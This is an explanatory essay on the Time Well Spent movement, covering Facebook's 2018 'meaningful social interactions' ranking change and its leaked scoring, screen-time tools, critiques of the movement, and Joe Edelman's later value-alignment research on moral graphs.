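Companies could also submit their own products. A spreadsheet that appears to come from the group's submission form holds nearly a hundred entries from June 2016 to August 2017. It doesn't identify its owner, but it is probably genuine because it offers applicants Time Well Spent's guidelines and workshops, and several applicants address Harris by name.

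The application form included the questions "What is your Mission Question?", "What makes your service designed for Time Well Spent?" and "How do you measure success?", along with others about users, team size and business model. The mission question had companies state their purpose before describing what they had built. Most applicants answered with a question that began "How can we", "How might we" or something similar, and many named an aim outside the app, such as meeting new friends, sleeping better or doing an extra hour of focused work.

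The answers about success were more varied. Some applicants had found measures that fit the group's ideas. A dating service counted the number of actual dates per week, and several companies wanted people to finish quickly and put the phone away. One applicant had discovered Time Well Spent while studying CouchSurfing's metrics. Others counted downloads, sales or registered users. At least two measured success partly by the time people spent using their products, and one of these counted hours of video watched. Quite a few admitted that they didn't know how to measure what they cared about and hoped the group could tell them.

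Nearly all the applicants were small. Most had teams of ten or fewer, many had not launched or had only a few thousand users, and only about one in ten listed advertising as a source of income. So the form attracted people who already agreed with the group and had little to give up. The form could not have certified anyone by itself, because applicants chose their own question and measure and did not have to provide proof. The spreadsheet links to a "curated" subset, which suggests that someone made a selection, but it gives no criteria.

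### Who decides what is good for users?

Any label would need criteria, and whoever set them would have to judge how other people should spend their time. Harris knew the danger of this, and joked at Stanford that he had been sure he knew what was good for Apture's readers because he was a smart 23-year-old from Stanford. He also disputed the industry's usual answer, that people click on what they want. He said people also click on things that outrage and upset them, so a click is poor evidence of what they want.

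Harris and Williams both looked instead to people's more considered wishes. Harris wanted devices to ask users what they want when they have time to reflect. Williams went further and suggested judging from the deathbed, since "nobody chooses to want to regret". That view has its own bias, because dying people who regret having worked too hard rarely have to pay next month's rent. An evening of silly videos can also be what a tired person needs. getAbstract similarly complains that it is unclear whether Harris sees any value in the virtual escapism that many people enjoy.

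In a study published in 2014, Facebook reduced the number of positive or negative posts that about 700,000 people saw for a week, and found that this very slightly changed the emotional tone of what they wrote. The manipulation appalled most commentators. Williams pointed out that all media affect people's moods, and that Facebook was at last measuring whether a design made people feel better or worse. He thought the public should have demanded that Facebook use this knowledge for their benefit.

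He was right that the knowledge is useful, but a company that quietly adjusts its feed to cheer people up is still deciding how they should feel. Harris's approach of asking users first is safer. For example, a phone might hold back notifications by default and let anyone who wants them turn them back on. Many people never change a default, so the designer still influences the result, but users who disagree can overrule it.

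### Can people simply restrain themselves?

Nir Eyal thinks the group put too much blame on designers. Eyal wrote *Hooked*, a guide for companies on building habit-forming products, and he argues that people can learn to manage the habits. In Lewis's 2017 Guardian feature, he compares technology companies to bakers, whom nobody blames for making delicious treats. People who find they use their phones too much can turn off notifications, install a blocker or put the phone in another room.

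Harris considered this hopeless. Recommendation software learns from billions of clicks what will keep each person watching, and he compared using it to playing chess against a computer that beats every human. He said that telling people to be more mindful of their phones was like telling the loser to manage their relationship with chess. The comparison is exaggerated, since plenty of people delete apps but nobody beats the best chess programs. Still, a person who vaguely intends to stop at eleven is up against a company that has tested thousands of ways to keep them watching.

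Williams's version is more careful. He thinks people need limits, and that religion and custom used to supply many of them. Now people have to "bring their own boundaries", and each new product adds to the work. To explain why this is so tiring, he cites the theory of ego depletion, which holds that willpower runs down with use. He suggests that poor people suffer most because they already have to make so many hard decisions. But when Martin Hagger and colleagues tested the theory in 23 laboratories in 2016, they found almost no effect. Williams's broader point doesn't depend on the theory, because setting limits takes time and know-how even if willpower never runs out.

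In *Unwired*, the legal scholar Gaia Bernstein agrees with the founders that self-help repeatedly fails and that responsibility should move from users to corporations. She draws on the history of tobacco and food to argue for government regulation, which Harris had only mentioned.

However, a story in Williams's book supports Eyal. At school in Texas, Williams put Tetris on his graphing calculator, played it through calculus lessons without deciding to, and failed a test for the first time. No company was tracking his time or selling advertisements. Better business models would not have prevented this, because he played Tetris when it was more fun than calculus.

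Eyal's own habits, however, support Harris. Lewis reports that Eyal has a timer at home that cuts off the internet at a set hour every day. The timer works because Eyal decided once, in advance, and doesn't have to persuade himself to log off every night. Harris wanted phone makers to build such limits into the phone, so that people could use them without knowing how to connect a timer to a router.

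## What did companies adopt, and where did the founders take the idea?

Facebook was the first very large company to adopt the phrase. According to Newton, Mark Zuckerberg wrote on 11 January 2018 that by bringing people closer together "we can help make sure that Facebook is time well spent". He said he was changing his product managers' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result, but to value that time more.

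Three weeks later, in its results for the last quarter of 2017, Facebook (2018) announced that its changes had reduced use by roughly 50 million hours a day, or about two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. WGBH's *We're Spending Less Time on Facebook and Mark Zuckerberg Says That's Great* (2018) gives the fall as roughly 5% of all time on the site, which means the average user had been spending a little over 40 minutes a day there.

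This decline began before the January announcement, after Facebook started showing fewer viral videos in the autumn of 2017. Facebook may not have caused all of it. Guynn (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg*, quotes Brian Wieser, an analyst who had seen use decline in August and September and thought the company was partly responding to a drop that had already begun. Facebook had not updated its figure for time per user since early 2016, as Nieman Lab's *Is Facebook celebrating time better spent, or time spent elsewhere?* (2018) pointed out, so outsiders had no recent baseline. The decline also does not show whether people would have regretted spending those two minutes on Facebook.

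Facebook's revenue rose 47% in the same quarter. An advertising business growing that fast could evidently afford a small cut in time.

### Points for comments

Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, described the new ranking system in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and rank them higher. His examples included a friend asking for advice and a news article that prompted a lot of discussion. The company called its new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

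The formula behind the target became public three years later, when Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described leaked company documents in their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text five, and a significant comment or message 30. Facebook then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group.

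Without those adjustments, a holiday photo with 100 likes would earn 100 points, while a post with ten likes and 20 long, furious comments would earn 610.

Edelman's time-well-spent metric could reverse that result. If the people who wrote the comments wished the next day that they had gone to bed, their evening would add nothing to it, while the people who smiled at the photo might count their minute as well spent. Newton noticed at the time that Zuckerberg and Harris disagreed about what "time well spent" meant. Zuckerberg meant that research showed people valued their time on Facebook and felt better afterwards, while Harris meant moving away from counting comments and shares, which Facebook was about to reward.

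Facebook also had a business reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using the site. By August 2018 its tests showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of people using Facebook each day, even though they spent less time on it. An employee in an internal training video gave both reasons, speaking of an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and adding that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

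### What Facebook's own researchers found

The change did some good. According to one memo, posts shared by close connections were more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". It received 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about animals and self-care struggled. Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But a team of Facebook data scientists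 cited his complaint in a memo and agreed that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had led it to shift its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These are the parties' own explanations, and they had reason to blame the algorithm rather than their own choices. But Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India, which makes a purely local cause less likely.

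The best evidence comes from Facebook's changes to its formula. Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation of leaked documents, reports that a staff member had asked in advance whether weighting reactions at five times a like would favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. When Facebook eventually cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, users saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active as before.

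Other fixes met more resistance. In 2020 Facebook stopped boosting civic and health posts based on how much discussion they were expected to cause as people shared them. Early tests had shown that this reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending the change to other subjects. According to her notes of the meeting, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". MSI was the measure the company had chosen as a stand-in for people's well-being.

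Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before social media existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* also quotes a spokesperson saying research showed that engagement with friends and family was better for people than the alternative. Both statements may well be true, but neither addresses the narrower finding that this formula spread more angry and misleading posts than a slightly different one would have.

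### Screen-time tools

In the summer of 2018, Apple and Google announced tools that show people how long they spend on their phones, and Facebook and Instagram followed at the start of August. In their article *"Time Well Spent"*, Jorge, Amaral and de Matos Alves (2022) went through seven such tools screen by screen and compared them with the companies' publicity. The companies promised users control, but the tools mostly counted time and offered only a few simple ways to disconnect.

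Someone who valued part of an evening on YouTube and regretted the rest would see only the total time, which wouldn't help her decide what to cut. Apple and Google could have asked users whether they were happy with their time, as Moment did. Other developers couldn't add the question because the companies gave them no way to build on the tools. Arielle Pardes, a WIRED journalist quoted by Jorge and colleagues, objected that people still had to dodge constant notifications and thousands of features designed to keep them scrolling.

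The tools partly met Harris's demand that phone makers build limits into the phone. But users have to turn most of these features on, and can then dismiss the reminder and keep watching.

### Co-option and personal responsibility

In August 2018, Quartz's *Technology's "Time Well Spent" movement has lost its meaning* argued that a social movement had become a marketing strategy, with companies getting credit for "a few cosmetic design changes" while their business stayed the same. "Cosmetic" is fair to the screen-time tools but not to the News Feed change, which was one of the largest Facebook had ever made. Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel made a sharper version of the criticism, which Jorge and colleagues also quote. They thought Facebook was putting the intensity of data extraction ahead of its extent, meaning it would accept fewer minutes if people liked and commented more during them. The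 point system leaked three years later fits this description well.

Harris argued that advertising is the underlying problem and addictive design only one of its results. On the day Facebook announced its tools, he gave an unscheduled speech at a conference on decentralising the web and did not mention the tools. He warned the audience that rebuilding today's systems without confronting the harm they do would only decentralise that harm.

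Edelman focused more on design. In his open letter to Zuckerberg, *Dear Zuck (and Facebook Product Teams)* (2018), he was pleased that the company had adopted his term and urged its teams to rebuild their products as "practice spaces", where people could practise acting in ways they find meaningful. A companion essay, *How to Design Social Systems (Without Causing Depression and War)* (2018), describes a design game he played over Skype with three Facebook designers. One wanted to get better at changing the subject when a conversation reached a dead end. Another suggested putting a bowl on the table where people could drop alternative topics without interrupting, then adapted the idea into a sidebar for Facebook comments.

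Edelman later described a more ambitious example on The Jim Rutt Show. When someone posted a news link about coal miners, the site would prompt them to explain why they cared. If they valued the relationships in their small town, the site would display that value above a much smaller link. Edelman expected readers to ask about the town instead of arguing about the president. Some would, but many people post political links because they want to argue.

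Scholars also objected that "time well spent" makes managing time a personal duty. Jorge and colleagues argue that the tools present the user as what needs recalibrating. Maya Indira Ganesh made the same criticism of Harris's new organisation in The Society Pages in 2018. She drew on Sarah Sharma's studies of taxi drivers and office workers, many of whom had little control over their own time. Logging off is not a real choice for many of the migrants who keep up with their families on social media, the small businesses that find customers there, and the millions of people who work through apps.

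Her criticism fits Harris's advice to turn off notifications, but it is less fair to the campaign as a whole, because he had ridiculed the idea that individuals could simply resist and had directed most of his demands at companies. Edelman came close to a reply in his essay, where he wrote that people who tried to stick to their values on these platforms would be "constantly fighting their design". But neither man had much to offer a driver whose employer requires him to keep an app open all day. His problem is the terms of his job, which a survey about whether his time was well spent might document but would not change.

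### Did Edelman's metric change the products?

Edelman told Rutt that his 2016 talk was "quite influential". He said that News Feed had adopted his metric, and that it had influenced some measurements at Siri, the iOS App Store and some Google products. He has also claimed that the metric led directly to changes in how these products rank what they show. This stronger claim needs better evidence, because a company can track a metric for years without using it in ranking.

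Edelman had contact with people inside the companies. His school, Human Systems (2020), said it had trained more than 300 product people and that its alumni had used its methods at Facebook, GitHub and Apple. He told Rutt that mentorship features in Facebook's groups came from people who had taken his classes. But all of these accounts, including the one about the Skype game, come from Edelman or his school.

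The closest thing to confirmation is a series of Facebook posts by Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin (2019), *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal*. Facebook had begun asking people which posts were "worth their time". It looked for signs that went with a yes, combined them with facts such as who posted the item and how much engagement it received, and predicted which links each person would find worthwhile. In May 2019 it began ranking links by these predictions, and in August it added photos and videos.

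This is recognisably the group's idea, and it affected ranking in one of the most widely used products in the world. However, the posts do not mention Edelman, and Facebook was already surveying its users daily in 2016. Facebook's question also left out Edelman's comparison with everything else a person could have been doing.

Edelman also said that Facebook had lowered its advertising revenue to move towards time well spent, but this claim does not fit the company's accounts very well. Rutt looked up the figures during the interview and objected that revenue had risen every year. Edelman answered that Facebook had lowered its projections in late 2016 and mid-2017, and that it could make up losses in one place by showing more advertisements in another. Facebook may have earned less than it could have, but its advertising revenue grew from $26.9 billion in 2016 to $39.9 billion in 2017.

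For Apple and Google, the only evidence is Edelman's own account. He likely influenced individual designers and quite possibly Facebook's survey question, but no company has publicly confirmed adopting his metric. A statement from someone who worked on News Feed ranking between 2016 and 2019 could settle the most important part of the question.

### The founders after 2018

Harris shifted his focus from attention to the wider effects of social media, and in the 2020s to artificial intelligence. He appeared in *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 documentary that brought criticism of addictive design to a mass audience. The Center for Humane Technology now criticizes AI companies on the same grounds, arguing that their incentives resemble those of social media companies. It presents litigation against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, as an example of its own impact.

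Williams's main later work is *Stand Out of Our Light*. It grew out of the first Nine Dots Prize, a $100,000 award he won in 2017 for answering whether digital technologies are making politics impossible. He treated distraction as a political problem because people who cannot work out what they want will struggle to govern themselves.

Edelman stayed closest to the original question of how to find out what people value. In 2023 he co-founded the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group that aims to make AI systems and institutions serve people's values, as he defines them. His survey had depended on human interviewers who needed a lot of practice. With language models, he could interview large numbers of people cheaply.

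### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Edelman tested this method in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They asked how an AI model should respond when people disagree about the right answer. They recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans to consider three deliberately divisive questions. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks a chatbot what to do.

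Each participant first talks to a chatbot about how the model should reply. Someone might begin with a slogan, such as that the model should defend life or defend choice. The chatbot asks for the reasons behind it until the person names something they would pay attention to in such a situation, for example whether a girl considering an abortion can talk to someone she trusts without being judged. The chatbot writes this on a values card, which the participant checks.

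Participants then compare cards by reading a short story about someone who switched from acting on one value to acting on another, and saying whether that person became wiser. If enough people agree, the researchers draw an arrow from the first value to the second. These arrows form a "moral graph", in which the values that people most often judge to be wiser rank highest. Each arrow applies only to a particular kind of situation, so a value that is wise for a frightened teenager may not be wise for a legislator.

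This differs from a vote because a value held by few people at the start can still win if others recognise it as an improvement on their own. The researchers report that this often happened with values from people who had relevant experience. For example, values from women who had sought advice about abortion tended to rise, although nobody had told the other participants to treat these women as experts.

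Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value had not come out as the wisest. These figures are high for such a subject, but people may have rated the process generously because they enjoyed a patient conversation about what matters to them. The study also stopped before training a model on the graph, so it doesn't show that the model would give better advice.

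The language model that conducts the interviews can still influence the result, because it writes the questions and the cards and helps write the stories that participants judge. A slightly more sympathetic story could reverse an arrow. Repeating the study with a different model would be a good test, since a graph that reflects people's values should come out much the same.

In 2025 Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan and many co-authors extended the argument in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They point out that an AI system can do exactly what its owner intends and still harm people, because the owner's goals may be bad for everyone else. A simple example would be a feed that maximises viewing time for an advertising company. Edelman and his co-authors therefore want to align institutions as well as AI systems with what people value.

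The paper argues that lists of preferences and loosely worded principles leave out too much for this purpose. A preference for another video looks the same whether it comes from a value, a habit or a moment of weakness. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would record why something matters to a person and how it relates to the norms around them, so that a system could tell a lasting value from a passing impulse. It outlines uses in five areas, including democratic regulation and AI agents that negotiate on people's behalf. The proposal is an untested research programme, and it would require far more change from institutions than Time Well Spent sought from Facebook.

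### Feeds in 2025 and 2026

Most large platforms still rely heavily on engagement. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's 2025 commentary *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, based partly on conversations with platform designers, found that companies often tie employees' performance targets, and with them bonuses and promotions, to engagement. A designer who makes an app calmer may therefore be paid less, even if the chief executive speaks in favor of well-being.

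Few platforms use surveys to rank posts directly, because good questions take effort to write, the answers are inconsistent, and frequent surveys annoy people. Many companies ask users about their general satisfaction but still rank posts by engagement.

The way companies test changes adds to the problem. If a team removes annoying notifications, use may dip in the first weeks, then recover over the following months as people come to like the app more. To detect that recovery, the company has to keep a "holdout" group on the old version for about a year and compare it with users on the new one. Platforms may run thousands of short tests a year, but most run no holdouts longer than three months, so a team may abandon the change before its benefits appear.

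*Improving social media for democratic discourse*, a white paper by Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2026), gives a similar account of the large platforms. Some companies are testing measures of well-being or meaningful interaction, but a change that reduces advertising views too much is unlikely to last. The researchers, who are neuroscientists at Columbia University, are interpreting the industry's incentives and have no new evidence from inside it. They propose, among other things, a feed that users could instruct in ordinary language, so that it would follow their conscious goals as well as their habits.

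The Georgetown commentary found more promising work at companies that do not depend entirely on advertising. Pinterest is a partial exception, as it sells advertising but also surveys users about whether its recommendations are inspiring and relevant, and uses the answers to judge new ranking models before launch. The dating app Hinge, which earns some of its money from subscriptions, asks people who have exchanged messages whether they met and how the date went. CouchSurfing was asking its hosts and guests similar questions in 2007.
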